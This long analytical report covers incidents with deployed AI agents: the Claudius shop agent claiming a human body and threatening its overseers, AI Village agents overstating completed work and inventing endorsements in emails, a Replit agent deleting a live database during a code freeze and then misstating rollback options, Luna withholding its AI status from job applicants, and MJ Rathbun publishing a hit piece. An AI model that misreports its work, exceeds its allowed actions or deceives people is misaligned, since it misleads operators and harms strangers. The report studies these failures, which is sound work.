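One possible explanation is role-play, and Anthropic writes that Claudius seemed to snap into playing a real human. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the underlying theory, in which a language model first learns to simulate many kinds of characters from its training text, and further training then selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. On this view, Claudius slipped from the assistant into a similar character, the human shopkeeper. The prompt supplied some of that character's details, since it called Claudius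 an owner and gave it a name, an email address and a "home office".

Experiments on other models show that such slips are possible. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) prompted three open-weights models to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded their activations, the numbers a network computes while it produces text. They took the average activation for the default assistant and subtracted the average across the roles the models had fully adopted. This gives a direction in activation space, and a response's position along it measures how close the model is to its default character. When the researchers pushed the activations slightly away from the assistant end, the models became more likely to fully adopt a role such as lawyer and to stop identifying themselves as AI. Pushing further often produced mystical, theatrical language.

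Lu and colleagues also tracked this position over the course of conversations. The models stayed near their default during coding and other bounded tasks, but moved away from it when users were emotionally vulnerable or demanded that the models reflect on their own workings. The subject of a conversation mattered, not just its length. This fits the second half of the Claudius episode, when employees were asking Claudius whether it could wear clothes. It fits the beginning less well, because Claudius invented Sarah while handling restocking, which is a bounded task. Also, none of the three models in the study was a Claude model.

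Anthropic also points to models' unpredictability with long contexts. By the end of March, the shop's history would have contained many messages written as a shopkeeper and only one line about being digital. Agents in the stock-trading simulations tended to continue whatever filled their context, and the same tendency could make one false detail lead to others. After a conversation with Sarah and a phone call to the office, the most natural continuation is a message from someone who can also turn up in person.

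False details in the set-up may also have contributed to the confusion. Anthropic had told Claudius that it was communicating by email when it was really using Slack, and Claudius found this out. An agent that finds one error in its prompt has some reason to doubt the rest, perhaps including what the prompt says about its identity. But that doubt would not explain why Claudius settled on being a man in a blazer, and Anthropic does not report when Claudius discovered the error, so it is unclear whether the discovery came before the episode.

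Reruns could tell these explanations apart. The researchers would start many copies of the agent from its saved history at noon on March 31, leave some untouched and change one thing in each of the other groups:

- Describe the agent as inventory software, with no owner's title and no home office. Fewer human claims would support role-play.
- Replace most of the history with a short, accurate summary. An improvement here would point to the long context.
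- Describe Slack as Slack. If this alone stopped the claims, the false set-up was to blame.
- Correct the restocking record as soon as Sarah appears in it. If the copies then stayed sane, one early error had snowballed.

The untouched copies matter as much as the others, because if only one in a hundred of them claimed a body, the original episode was largely bad luck. Neither of Anthropic's reports on the shop contains such a comparison. For now, the best-supported explanation is that the agent was role-playing and that accumulating false details reinforced the role, because experiments have shown something similar in other models. But it doesn't explain the first error.

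### Why confusion matters when the goal is unchanged

Claudius was still trying to run its shop on April 1, but whom it trusted and what it thought it could do had changed. Both affect whether an operator can control an agent. Claudius treated an accurate correction as misconduct and threatened to replace Andon Labs, which helped to oversee the experiment. Anthropic compares how quickly Claudius became suspicious to other findings about models that are too righteous and over-eager, in ways that could harm legitimate businesses. The recovery is hardly more reassuring, because a meeting that Claudius invented ended the episode after hours of true statements from staff had failed to.

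Confusion about other people's identities can have the same effect. Anthropic reports that in the second phase of the project, staff were voting on a name for the shop's CEO agent when Claudius announced that an employee called Mihir had been elected as the actual CEO. The project's overseers had to take back control. Claudius was ready to take orders from the wrong person, though it still aimed to make a profit.

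When agents mix up their own actions, their reports of what they did become inaccurate, and operators rely heavily on those reports. In the blog case, one agent's false report led another to disown an accurate one. Belief in a simulation is potentially more serious, because an agent that thinks its surroundings are unreal has less reason to be careful with the people in them. It might also behave well only because it expects to be graded. This second risk is hypothetical so far. Neither the Village team nor Kozobarich and Horwitz trace any harmful act to Gemini 3 Pro's talk of simulation.

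Anthropic also warns that if many businesses run agents built on similar models, the agents may go wrong for similar reasons, and one odd episode could set off others.

### Whether the human claims came back

Later reports describe no clear repeat of the episode. Anthropic's account of the second phase, which used newer models, mentions the blazer only as something from the past. Andon Labs' findings from seven machines include no case of an agent claiming to have a human body, although its staff could read almost every customer interaction. Graham did tell CBS News that Claudius had invited an employee to come down to the eighth floor and look for a blue blazer and a red tie. He gave no date, but the clothes match, so he was probably retelling the April episode. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, which summarizes a theory Marks and colleagues set out in February 2026, still uses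 the blazer as its example of an assistant describing itself as human.

This is encouraging but weak evidence that the problem has gone away. The reports on the vending machines describe selected incidents and do not count identity errors, so they might omit brief lapses that nobody found funny or alarming. Both came out before Andon Labs opened its store and café, where the agents deal with members of the public who may not know what a language model can and cannot do.

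## False reports to operators, staff and reporters

An operator who leaves an agent alone for a week learns what it did mainly from the agent's own reports. The operator can check some claims, for example by counting the emails in the outbox, but checking everything would cancel much of the benefit of handing over the work. A false report can therefore do harm even when the failure behind it was minor, because the operator bases the next decision on it.

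### Lies, confabulation and overreporting

People usually call a false statement a lie when the speaker knows it is false and wants somebody to believe it. Nobody can directly observe what an agent knows or wants, but an investigator can often read its context and the reasoning it wrote before it acted. Judged on that evidence, an agent lies if the truth was in its context and its chain of thought contained a plan to say something else. Suppose an agent has sent two emails but reports sending twenty. It is lying if it had the outbox in its context and reasoned that twenty would look better. If the outbox had dropped out of its context and it wrote "twenty" because that sounded like a normal day's work, it was confabulating.

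Overreporting means claiming more work or success than the agent's own record supports. The term applies whatever the cause, so the agent that sent two emails overreports in both versions of the example.

Many field cases are hard to classify because the truth was in the agent's context but its reasoning contained no plan to hide it. For example, Claude Opus 4.1 told strangers that a charity had validated one of the Village's tools, even though its memory file recorded the charity's rejection. Tekofsky, in *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, suggests this was doublethink, in which a model holds two contradictory beliefs without noticing the conflict. She declines to call such statements lies because nobody knows what the agent truly intended.

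*AI Deception* (2025), a survey of research on the subject, defines deception as causing people or other agents to hold false beliefs that benefit the system. This definition doesn't depend on intent, so an evaluator can apply it without reading the chain of thought. However, it doesn't distinguish a planned falsehood from a memory error that happens to benefit the agent. An operator deciding whether to trust a report may not care about the difference, but a developer trying to fix the agent should, because improving the agent's memory might prevent such errors but wouldn't stop it from planning falsehoods.

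### Work that agents reported but had not done

In the summer of 2025, the Village's agents designed a benchmark of test tasks and then attempted them. The AI Village team found that Claude Opus 4 claimed to have completed over 50 tests when it had done only a fraction of them. According to Tekofsky, it rushed through the tasks, writing descriptions of documents instead of the documents and building interfaces that did nothing. It tested one of these interfaces superficially, gave up, then reported success and claimed extra features that did not exist.

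On the same assignment, Claude Sonnet 3.7 overstated its work by claiming to have programmed a controller for wheeled robots, though it had no robot and had run no tests.

Forgetting might explain part of Opus 4's total. It worked on the tasks over many sessions, and when it condensed its memory, it could have turned a note describing a test into a record of a finished one. Forgetting is a worse explanation for its report about the interface, because Opus 4 had apparently only just given up on testing the interface when it reported success.

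The agents later competed to play as many games as possible in a week. Claude Opus 4.1 claimed to be winning at Mahjong, a tile-matching game, but it never matched any tiles. Agents of that period were poor at using graphical interfaces, so Opus 4.1 may have misread the board. But an agent that misreads boards at random should sometimes think it is losing a game it is winning, and Tekofsky describes no such error by Opus 4.1.

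Sonnet 3.7's overreporting varied across tasks. In the games, it recognized when it was making no progress. GPT-5 also reported its games truthfully, as far as Tekofsky could tell, though it had been in the Village for a much shorter time than most of the other agents.

Sonnet 3.7's false report about its online merchandise store is harder to explain as the result of a misread screen. It said it had sent outreach emails and that the store had Instagram and Google landing pages. A fan following the project then wrote to point out that none of this had happened. Sonnet 3.7 could have checked the email claim in a few steps, because sending an email leaves a copy in the outbox. Most businesses that use agents have no outside followers to correct such reports.

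These errors mostly made the agents look better. Gemini 2.5 Pro was a partial exception because it sometimes understated what was possible, blaming software bugs for its own misclicks and giving up on tasks it could have continued. But this also shifted blame away from the agent, and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes overreported too, though less extremely than the Claude models. Tekofsky collected memorable examples rather than counting errors, so her article would probably have left out an agent that sent twelve emails and reported ten.

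Training could produce such a bias without any plan to deceive. If the people or programs that grade a model's work reward confident claims of success and seldom check them, the model may learn to write such claims by default. The Village logs are not enough to confirm this because they record only what the agents did after training.

An agent can also mislead its operator with an accurate report. Gemini 3 Pro met a goal of reaching "inbox zero" by archiving every email at once. An operator told only that the inbox was empty would reasonably assume that the agent had dealt with the mail.

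### o3's placeholder data

When OpenAI's o3 could not find the data it needed, it tended to make up a plausible substitute and later treat it as real. The AI Village team tested this by giving o3 a fresh memory file and asking it to make a Twitter account. o3 got stuck and proposed an invented name and password as placeholders.

A placeholder is harmless as long as the agent remembers that it is one. Tekofsky's explanation is that o3 loses this information when it compacts its memory. In one session, o3 writes down an invented account name and notes that it is invented. When o3 later compacts its memory, it keeps the name but drops the note. A later session then starts with the name in the memory file and nothing to mark it as invented, so o3 reports it as a fact.

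If that is what happened, o3 made a false statement without ever lying. It was open about inventing the data at the time, and when it later misled somebody, nothing in its context showed that the data was fake. An investigator who read only the reasoning behind the final report would find no sign of a problem, because o3 had invented the data in an earlier session.

The Village team then compared how often different models invented placeholders and forgot that they were fake. Tekofsky gives no figures, but she reports that o3 did this a lot and that no other agent had the habit. In another trial, agents with fresh memories had to create personal websites, and o3 built its site around an imaginary person called Alex Doe. These trials are more informative than most observations from the Village because the agents had fresh memories, so months of accumulated notes can't explain the inventions.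 The trials don't show how often o3 would forget an invention if its scaffold kept the warning attached to it.

o3 told some convenient falsehoods that lost warnings cannot explain. For example, when viewers asked for the result of a vote on its leadership, o3 made up a count in its own favor without checking the votes.

### The search for stated intent

In November 2025, Tekofsky wrote that the team had run 16 models for dozens to hundreds of hours without noticing a "smoking gun", meaning an agent that expressed an intent to lie in its chain of thought and then lied. The false claims by o3 and the Claude models led the team to search more thoroughly. It later reviewed 109,000 summaries of the agents' chains of thought and found 64 cases in which an agent expressed an intent to fabricate information and then did so, reporting fake web addresses or actions it never took.

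The 64 cases come to about one in 1,700 summaries, or 0.06%. This figure understates how often the agents lied when they reported to someone, because each summary covers one step of reasoning, and most steps lead to a click, a scroll or some typing rather than a report. If one step in 100 produced a report, for example, the 109,000 steps would contain 1,090 reports, and the 64 cases would make up almost 6% of them. The team has not published the number of reports, so the real percentage is unknown.

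The count probably also misses cases. The team searched summaries, and a summary can leave out a passing remark such as "I'll just say I sent it". The full chain of thought would be better evidence but still incomplete, because an agent can act on something it never writes down. When Tekofsky looked at Sonnet 3.7's reasoning about engagement numbers it had invented for a game, she found only a note about including growth figures "to demonstrate relevance", which a reviewer looking for a plan to fabricate would pass over.

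Some of the 64 cases may be less serious than they sound. An agent that decides to use a made-up web address for now has expressed an intent to fabricate, but it may plan to replace the address before anyone relies on it. o3 routinely did this sort of thing. In its review of 2025, the team did not describe the cases individually or name the models that produced them, so readers cannot tell forgotten placeholders from attempts to deceive.

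Still, the search is good evidence that some false statements by agents in the field are not accidental. The vending-machine agent that invented a pricing team is a similar case from outside the Village. The Village team reports that agents from late 2025 tended to be more truthful than earlier ones that year, though it gives no separate count of the newer agents' fabrications.

### Luna and the reporters

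In April 2026, Luna, the agent that runs Andon Market, told an NBC News reporter that the store sold tea, which it did not. According to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*, which summarizes NBC's report, Luna also claimed to have signed the lease, although the signing legally required a human notary. The founders of Andon Labs had signed it.

At the time, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 did Luna's reasoning in text, and Google's Gemini Flash-Lite handled its speech. NBC reported that the voice model was faster and cheaper but more prone to confusion. Callers therefore spoke to a weaker model than the one that chose the store's stock and wrote its emails. If Luna made the two claims by phone, as seems likely, they are poor evidence about how truthful Sonnet 4.6 is. They are still relevant to Andon Labs' choice of scaffold, because callers had no reason to suspect that the voice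 model might have less information about the store than the model managing it.

The tea claim looks like confabulation. Tea is a plausible product for a shop that sells candles and books, and Luna had nothing to gain from sending customers to look for something the shop did not stock. Calling the claim a lie would require knowing that the voice model had an accurate stock list in its context. Luna again listed tea among the store's products in an interview with Sherwood News, but the store may have started selling it by then.

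The lease claim made Luna look more important, as did its statement to Sherwood News that it owned the store, which Andon Labs had paid for. However, human managers also say "I signed the lease" when somebody else signed it, and Luna did make most of the decisions about the shop. The claim was false, but Luna may have been continuing in the role of proprietor, much as Claudius did, rather than trying to take credit.

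Press coverage and incident databases seldom make these distinctions. The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, lists Luna's "lying about its actions" among the direct harms to people's rights and working conditions. An estimate of how often agents lie based on such entries would also count confabulations.

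### What Luna left out of its job listings

Luna's treatment of job applicants was more deliberate than its remarks about tea. The Next Web reports that it did not always disclose that it was an AI unless somebody asked directly. Luna advertised the jobs on Indeed and conducted the interviews itself, in five to 15 minutes each. RetailWire reports that it did most of the talking and offered jobs to about half of the applicants.

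Luna said that being run by an AI was "not something I'd lead with in a job listing", because the information would confuse candidates and probably put off good ones before they had read about the role.

Luna chose not to mention in its job advertisements who would be managing the new hires because it expected good applicants to be less interested if they knew. That reason counts against it, since Luna expected the information to matter to their decision and withheld it at the stage when doing so would help fill the jobs. Still, leaving something out is different from stating a falsehood, employers routinely choose what to put in an advertisement, and the reports suggest that Luna told the truth when an applicant asked.

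Forgetting cannot explain this, because the stated reason depends on Luna knowing that it was an AI. Under the definition in *AI Deception*, Luna deceived any applicant who was interviewed believing that the manager was human, because that belief made recruitment easier. It is less clear whether Luna also disobeyed Andon Labs. The Next Web mentions no instruction about disclosure, so Luna may have faithfully pursued its assigned goal under instructions that did not require it to say that it was an AI.

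### The Replit database

A false report is especially dangerous when the person who receives it has to decide quickly what to do. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, an online community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with a coding agent from the company Replit. He described what he wanted in ordinary language, and the agent wrote and ran the code. Lemkin was in constant contact with the agent, so it was supervised far more closely than the agents in the Village.

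On July 17, the eighth day, Lemkin posted that the agent "kept covering up bugs and issues by creating fake data, fake reports", and that it had lied about a unit test, an automatic check on a small piece of code. The agent then deleted the production database, which held the app's live data, during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything. TechTarget reconstructed this sequence from his posts.

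SaaStr says it lost 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles. The agent had kept changing code during freezes despite repeated instructions not to, including eleven warnings in capital letters. After the deletion, it falsely told its users that they could not roll back the database because it had "destroyed all database versions". SaaStr later recovered the data but says the agent's claim nearly prevented the recovery.

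SaaStr accuses the agent of deception and of trying to conceal the deletion, although it puts "lied" in quotation marks. Confabulation is a better explanation than lying for the agent's false claim that the data could not be recovered. According to SaaStr's list of causes, the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups and rollbacks, so its context probably did not contain the right answer. The claim also made the agent's mistake look worse, since a deletion nobody can undo is more serious than one a user can reverse in minutes. The agent was still at fault for stating as fact something it had not checked.

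The fake data and the false test result are more troubling because they hid faults from the person who needed to know about them, and because an agent that has just run a test normally has the result in its context. If Lemkin's description is right, the agent at least overreported. Neither his posts, as TechTarget quotes them, nor SaaStr's account includes the agent's reasoning, so it is impossible to tell whether the agent planned to mislead him or filled gaps in a half-working app with invented records and then lost track of them, as o3 did.

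According to Fortune, the agent admitted to running unauthorized commands, violating explicit instructions and "panicking" when database queries came back empty. It also wrote that it had made "a catastrophic error in judgment". Lemkin could check that it had deleted the data and ignored the freeze, but not whether it had panicked. That explanation may be as unfounded as what it said about the backups.

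Within 72 hours, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced changes to the product. Replit separated development databases from live ones (SaaStr had not realized they were the same) and gave the agent mandatory access to the company's documentation. The documentation should prevent another false claim about rollbacks if ignorance caused the first one, but it would not stop an agent from inventing test results. SaaStr advises independently verifying what an agent says about critical systems. Checking the claim about rollbacks would have taken only a few minutes, because Replit's public quick-start guide explained that a rollback also reverses database changes, as The Stack points out.

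## Unsolicited and misleading messages to strangers

Unlike an agent's operator, the people who receive its emails can't check them against its records. They never agreed to deal with an AI agent, they don't know its goal, and they usually see only one of its many messages. If the agent falsely claims in an email that a well-known charity has adopted its software, the recipient may have to contact the charity to find out that the claim is false.

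Even a truthful unsolicited message can do some harm, because it takes up the time of someone who didn't ask for it. In late 2025, the AI Village's agents sent charities and journalists emails full of false claims, and at Christmas one agent sent a famous programmer an accurate but very unwelcome thank-you note.

### The Heifer International emails

In autumn 2025 the Village's agents had the goal of reducing global poverty as much as they could. Claude Opus 4.1 built a web tool for checking whether somebody qualifies for benefits, and the Claude agents emailed charities to promote it. According to Tekofsky, only Heifer International answered. Different representatives sent explicit refusals to Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Kozobarich thinks the refusal was probably automated, in which case people at Heifer may not have looked at the tool at all.

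Sonnet 4.5 wrote in its chain of thought that Heifer had "politely declined but engaged with our outreach", and it concluded that the charity had read and reviewed the tool. From there the agents' claims moved further and further from the refusal:

- Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that Heifer had declined the tool but had also "validated" it, and that this counted as "social proof".
- In its emails, Sonnet 4.5 wrote that Heifer found the tool valuable. It told another charity, GiveDirectly, that Heifer had tested how fast the tool loaded, although o3 had done that. At one point it said that a Senior Director had tested the tool.
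- Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that Heifer had fully adopted the tool, and it invented one or two other charities that were about to start using it.
- Claude Sonnet 3.7 made similar claims about adoption and added that Heifer had praised the tool's potential for addiction recovery programs.
- Opus 4.1 began by combining its own refusal with Sonnet 4.5's "social proof". Dozens of emails later, it was describing the tool as "Heifer International validated and deploying globally".

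Kozobarich reports that by the end of the campaign, the agents were telling people that Heifer's teams used the tool to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people and had cut manual screening time by 90%.

The agents could have written "validated" because they misread a polite refusal, which is an ordinary mistake. But a misreading can't explain the 90% figure, because nobody at Heifer was using the tool, so there was no screening time to measure. All the errors also made the tool look better. Opus 4.1's error is the hardest to excuse because its memory file still recorded the refusal, though Tekofsky found no stated intent to lie in any of the Claude agents' reasoning. Kozobarich adds that the agents saved the supposed validation in memory as something to include in all future outreach, so later sessions started with an instruction to repeat it.

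Over two weeks, in this campaign and another for a puzzle game, four Claude models tried to send about 300 emails, most of which contained false claims. The agents had invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone. An agent that is better at finding addresses could make the same false claims to far more people.

### The puzzle-game emails

In the puzzle-game campaign, the agents' goal was to create a popular daily game like Wordle. They built a copy of Connections, a *New York Times* word game, and wrote to games journalists and podcast hosts about it. This campaign is a useful comparison because it did not start with a misunderstood reply.

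Most of the Claude agents sent about five to ten accurate emails before they began adding false claims. Haiku 4.5 wrote that "major healthcare organizations nationwide" had deployed the game. Opus 4.1 wrote that many teachers were already using it as a warm-up activity in class. Sonnet 3.7 invented teacher testimonials and engagement numbers. Sonnet 4.5 made false claims from the start, saying it had followed the channel Wanderbots "for years" when the Village was less than a year old.

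This kind of exaggeration therefore did not require the Heifer misunderstanding. Writing many promotional emails in a row may be enough. An agent's first email can simply describe the game, but in later ones the agent may try to include what such emails usually contain, such as user numbers and testimonials. Because it has none, it may invent them and then copy them into later emails. This would resemble the pattern-copying in the stock-trading simulations, but nobody has tested it on outreach emails.

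The same agents worked on both campaigns, so the comparison is imperfect. The Village team lists the poverty goal before the game, so the agents may have carried over a habit of citing adopters. The accurate early emails are evidence against this, because a carried-over habit should have appeared from the start.

Other models sent far fewer emails. GPT-5 sent seven, which repeated the Heifer claims and included made-up endorsements. Gemini 2.5 Pro also sent seven, all truthful, and o3 sent none. Gemini's seven emails are too few to show that it is more honest. Most of the Claude agents were also accurate in their first few puzzle-game emails, so Gemini may have stopped before the point where the others went wrong, although GPT-5's emails show that false claims can appear within seven.

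### Promises to study participants

Making false promises to people who are deciding whether to take part in research is more serious than inventing a fan of a word game. The agents came close to making such promises earlier in 2025 with their human-subjects experiment on how far people trust AI recommendations. In their plans, they promised money and confidentiality that they could not provide. They also promised approval from an ethics board, the committee that normally checks whether a study treats its participants properly, although no board had seen the design.

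According to Tekofsky, the operators sent the agents three messages to keep them from misleading participants, and suggested a design without these promises. GPT-5 had meanwhile written its own survey, which falsely promised payment and mentioned an ethics review board, but it never shared it. The false promises seem to have stayed in drafts, partly because staff were reading along and partly by luck.

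The agents eventually recruited 39 people. Sonnet 3.7 did most of the recruiting, first with a large email campaign, again mostly to invented addresses, and then with a post on Twitter. One email was meant for Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, but Tekofsky did not know whether it had reached him. Opus 4.1 wrote the survey and mistakenly left out the experimental condition, the feature that was supposed to differ between groups, so the participants gave their time to an experiment that could not answer its question.

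### The Christmas email to Rob Pike

For the holidays, the Village's operators set the goal "Do random acts of kindness." On December 25, Claude Opus 4.5 interpreted this as sending thank-you emails to famous programmers. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, reconstructed the events from the Village's logs. That morning, the agent wrote to Anders Hejlsberg and Guido van Rossum, then chose Rob Pike, who co-created the programming language Go and the text encoding UTF-8. It found his email address by adding ".patch" to the web address of a change he had made to Go's code on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The resulting page shows the author's full email address.

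Opus 4.5 needed several short sessions to fill in the email's address, subject and text. About six minutes after it reported finding the address, it declared "Act #3 COMPLETE". Its evidence was that its Sent folder had grown from 58 emails to 59. This confirmed that the email had gone out, but not that Pike would find it kind. The agent was already considering whom to thank next.

The email praised Pike's work over six paragraphs. It named the model and the project, and included a notice at the bottom that he was interacting with an AI system. Unlike the Heifer emails, it was not an attempt to mislead anyone. Pike still responded with an obscene post on the social network Bluesky, in which he attacked the AI industry for its spending and its damage to the planet and wrote, "I can't remember the last time I was this angry."

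Pike wasn't the only one to object. A summary from the Village, quoted in It's FOSS's *Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious*, mentions complaints from van Rossum and Dan Abramov, another programmer, and refers to "hundreds of unsolicited emails". If that figure is right, it must cover several agents, since Opus 4.5's Sent folder held only 59 messages after the one to Pike. GPT-5.2, for example, had thanked The Carpentries, a non-profit that teaches research computing, and added that no reply was needed.

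Willison criticised the operators more than the agent. He thought Tekofsky's November 21 article about the 300 emails missed the point by emphasising false claims. He argued that agents will obviously make mistakes and that the real problem was letting them email strangers without a person reviewing the messages first. He also disliked the sender's name, "Claude Opus 4.5", because some people blamed Anthropic, which was not involved in running the experiment.

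Adam Binksmith, who co-created the Village, replied that the agents had not been emailing many people until recently. The team had now changed the agents' prompt to tell them not to send unsolicited emails. He conceded the team probably should have done this when the agents began writing to organisations about poverty. But he defended giving them email accounts, because the project aims to find out how well agents handle real tasks such as running a merchandise store. He thought the emails had wasted very little time. Hawking mocked this defence as breezy in the *Gizmodo* article *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent’s Unsolicited ‘Act of Kindness’*.

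Binksmith reported that the agents were following the new rule so far, and according to the Village's summary they turned to designing ways for people to opt in to acts of kindness. The rule is still only text in a prompt. Willison first thought it would be safer to take away the agents' email accounts, then realised that an agent with a browser could register for a free account elsewhere. An operator who wants agents to have full use of a computer therefore has to rely partly on them to obey the rule. The rule also has a drawback, as the 2026 fundraiser showed.

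### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

The email to Pike was friendly, but in February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who had turned down its code. Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts with about 130 million downloads a month. He explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the project had been receiving many poor contributions written with AI, so it now required a human who could show that they understood any new code.

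MJ Rathbun, which ran on OpenClaw, proposed a small change to make matplotlib faster, in response to a task the maintainers had set aside for beginners. Shambaugh had spent more time describing the task than he would have needed to make the change himself, because he wanted newcomers to learn from it. He closed the request as a matter of routine. The maintainers later decided the improvement was too fragile to be worth having.

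The agent replied with a link to a blog post about Shambaugh's "gatekeeping". In the post, it accused him of prejudice and said he had acted out of insecurity, to protect his "little fiefdom". To support this, the agent had looked through his past contributions and searched the internet for personal information about him. Shambaugh says the agent also presented invented details as fact. In a second post, the agent listed "Research is weaponizable" as one of its lessons. It later apologized but kept submitting code to other projects.

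Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw about the attack took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked directly to its blog rather than to his account or the full discussion. The technology news site *Ars Technica* then covered the story with quotations attributed to Shambaugh, which the site admitted an AI tool had made up.

### What the operator told MJ Rathbun

The agent's operator came forward anonymously after six days and described the project as a social experiment. In a statement that Shambaugh published, the operator said the agent's main job was to find bugs in scientific software, fix them and submit the fixes. It was also told to blog often about its work. It ran on a virtual machine and switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything it was doing.

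The operator supervised the agent day to day with messages of five to ten words. When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denies ordering the attack or reading the post beforehand. One line of the operator's statement reads "I did tell it what to say", but the surrounding denials suggest a missing "not", and The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open source developer* also treats the statement as a denial. After the agent passed on the angry reactions, the operator told it, "you should act more professional". The operator does not explain in the statement why the agent kept running for six days after the attack.

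The operator also released the agent's SOUL.md, the file in which OpenClaw keeps an agent's personality. It contained a description of the agent as a "scientific programming God" and instructions to have strong opinions, support free speech and not let humans or AI "bully or intimidate" it. Under the heading "The Only Real Rule" was the line "Don't be an asshole". The agent broke that rule, though an agent following the rest of the file could easily have interpreted a closed request as bullying. The agent could edit the file, and the operator does not know when some of the combative lines were added.

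All this depends heavily on the word of an anonymous person. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post without direction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human wrote it while posing as an agent. The best evidence for autonomy is the GitHub record. Shambaugh found that the agent was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and that it published the attack eight hours into this stretch. But the record doesn't include private messages between the operator and the agent. Willison (2026) thought the attack looked like something an OpenClaw agent might do on its own, but noted that an operator could easily prompt an agent to do the same. Shambaugh's 75% seems reasonable, but he inferred it from indirect evidence, and nobody has published the agent's reasoning or full logs.

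### Who is responsible

The main argument for blaming the models is that nobody appears to have told the Village's agents to invent adopters, and on the most likely account nobody told MJ Rathbun to attack Shambaugh. A model that makes up a 90% saving will presumably do so for other operators too, and only its developer can change how it was trained. Shambaugh also points out that MJ Rathbun's personality file contained none of the elaborate tricks that people normally use to get past a model's safety training. However, outsiders don't know which model wrote the attack, so they can't tell from this case which developer needs to change its training.

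The agents contacted strangers because of their goals. An agent that has to make a game popular, and has no friends or customers, can hardly avoid writing to people it doesn't know. Emailing Pike was a clumsy but recognisable interpretation of "random acts of kindness". But the agents did not have to lie to pursue their goals, since Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote truthful emails in the same project. MJ Rathbun, whose goal was to fix bugs, had even less reason to write about a maintainer's psychology.

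The operators had the most control over whether these messages reached anyone, because they supplied the accounts and, unlike the recipients, could read what the agents were doing. AI Weirdness' *It's 11:00 pm. Do you know where your AI agent is?* argues that an agent that can email real people is no longer in a sandbox, an environment that contains the effects of its mistakes. The Village's operators had reminded the agents that they could use email to recruit for the study. They introduced the rule against unsolicited messages only after the Pike email, about five weeks after publishing an article on the false claims. MJ Rathbun's operator did worse, telling the agent to stop asking when it reported comments and apparently asked how to respond.

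In the operators' defence, the AI Village team argues that although all of its incidents could have been foreseen, it is hard to predict how severe a particular failure will be. That is a good reason to run such experiments, but also to have somebody read the emails before they go out. With review, the team would still have learned what the agents tried to send, and the experiment would not have burdened the charities. The team would, however, have needed more staff and learned less about how agents cope entirely on their own. Developers are responsible for a model's tendency to make things up, but operators are responsible for letting an agent send unreviewed messages to strangers, even if the messages are true.

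People can hold an operator responsible only if they know who the operator is. Shambaugh wants rules that would make agents identifiable, connect them to their owners and make operators liable for what their agents do. The Village's emails show how much a simple label can help. The one to Pike named the project and gave its web address. Willison still could not easily find the email through the public interface, so he downloaded the site's data and had a coding agent search it. He published a timeline the next day and soon had an answer from the people in charge. MJ Rathbun's operator has apologized to Shambaugh but has never given a name.

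## Agents talked into acting against their operators

An agent that runs a shop works for its operator but spends most of its time talking to customers. The operator's and customers' interests are usually compatible, since a customer who pays a fair price gets a snack and the shop makes a profit. But when a customer asks for a free snack, the agent has to put one of them first. In the shops that Anthropic and Andon Labs set up, the agents often put the customer first, although they had instructions to make money.

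An agent may act against its operator because it believes a customer's false claim, or it may know the facts and agree anyway because the customer wants it to. One way to tell which happened is to ask whether the agent's decision would have been right for the operator if everything the customer said had been true. If so, the agent was gullible; otherwise, it was too eager to please or bad at business.

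Some people created a Slack profile identical to that of an Andon Labs employee and used it to persuade the company's vending machine agent to resell Apple MacBooks for $5 each. The agent could see only the names of Slack users, so it had no good way to tell the impostor from the employee. Obeying a real employee would have been defensible even at that price, because a company may choose to sell laptops at a loss. No order went through because a person still had to complete each purchase.

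A customer talked an agent running Claude Sonnet 4 into a bad deal for its shop without lying to it. The agent was offering $50 of store credit for $1 during a "Happy Hour", and the customer asked to buy 1,000 of these credits for $1,000. The agent first took this to mean $1,000 of credit for $1,000, which would have done the shop no harm. After the customer told it to do the math correctly, it agreed to give him $50,000 of credit and called the deal "an incredible business investment". It then let him pay the $1,000 out of his new credit. Andon Labs puts the loss at $49,000, though this was in promised goods rather than cash, and the agent later cancelled orders from the promotion.

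The agent had written both figures in its own message, so it had the information. Andon Labs also blames poor general reasoning, since the agent offered another customer a Tesla Cybertruck for $1.

### Discounts and metal cubes

In the first phase of Project Vend, staff used Slack to talk Claudius into issuing numerous discount codes. It then let many other people use those discounts to reduce prices it had already quoted them. It also gave some items away, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube.

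An employee jokingly asked Claudius for a metal cube, others made similar requests, and Claudius began quoting prices for metal goods without looking up what they cost. According to Anthropic, the shop's net worth fell most steeply when Claudius bought a lot of cubes and then priced them below what it had paid. The customers' enthusiasm encouraged this, but Claudius could have pleased them almost as well by checking the cost and adding a margin, so carelessness explains the loss at least as well as generosity does.

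Carelessness explains the discounts less well because an employee pointed out the problem. Claudius was offering Anthropic employees 25% off, and the employee remarked that they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius called this an excellent point, and after more discussion it announced a plan to simplify its prices and abolish discount codes. Within days it was issuing them again. Its notes may no longer have included the plan, since Anthropic describes memory as a substantial problem in this phase. Or Claudius may never have firmly adopted the plan, since it agreed with the employee who criticized the discounts and then with the next people who asked for one.

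Leniency toward customers can't account for all of the shop's poor results. A customer offered Claudius $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which costs $15 online, and Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. An agent that was merely too eager to please would have ordered it at once.

### The shop's "CEO"

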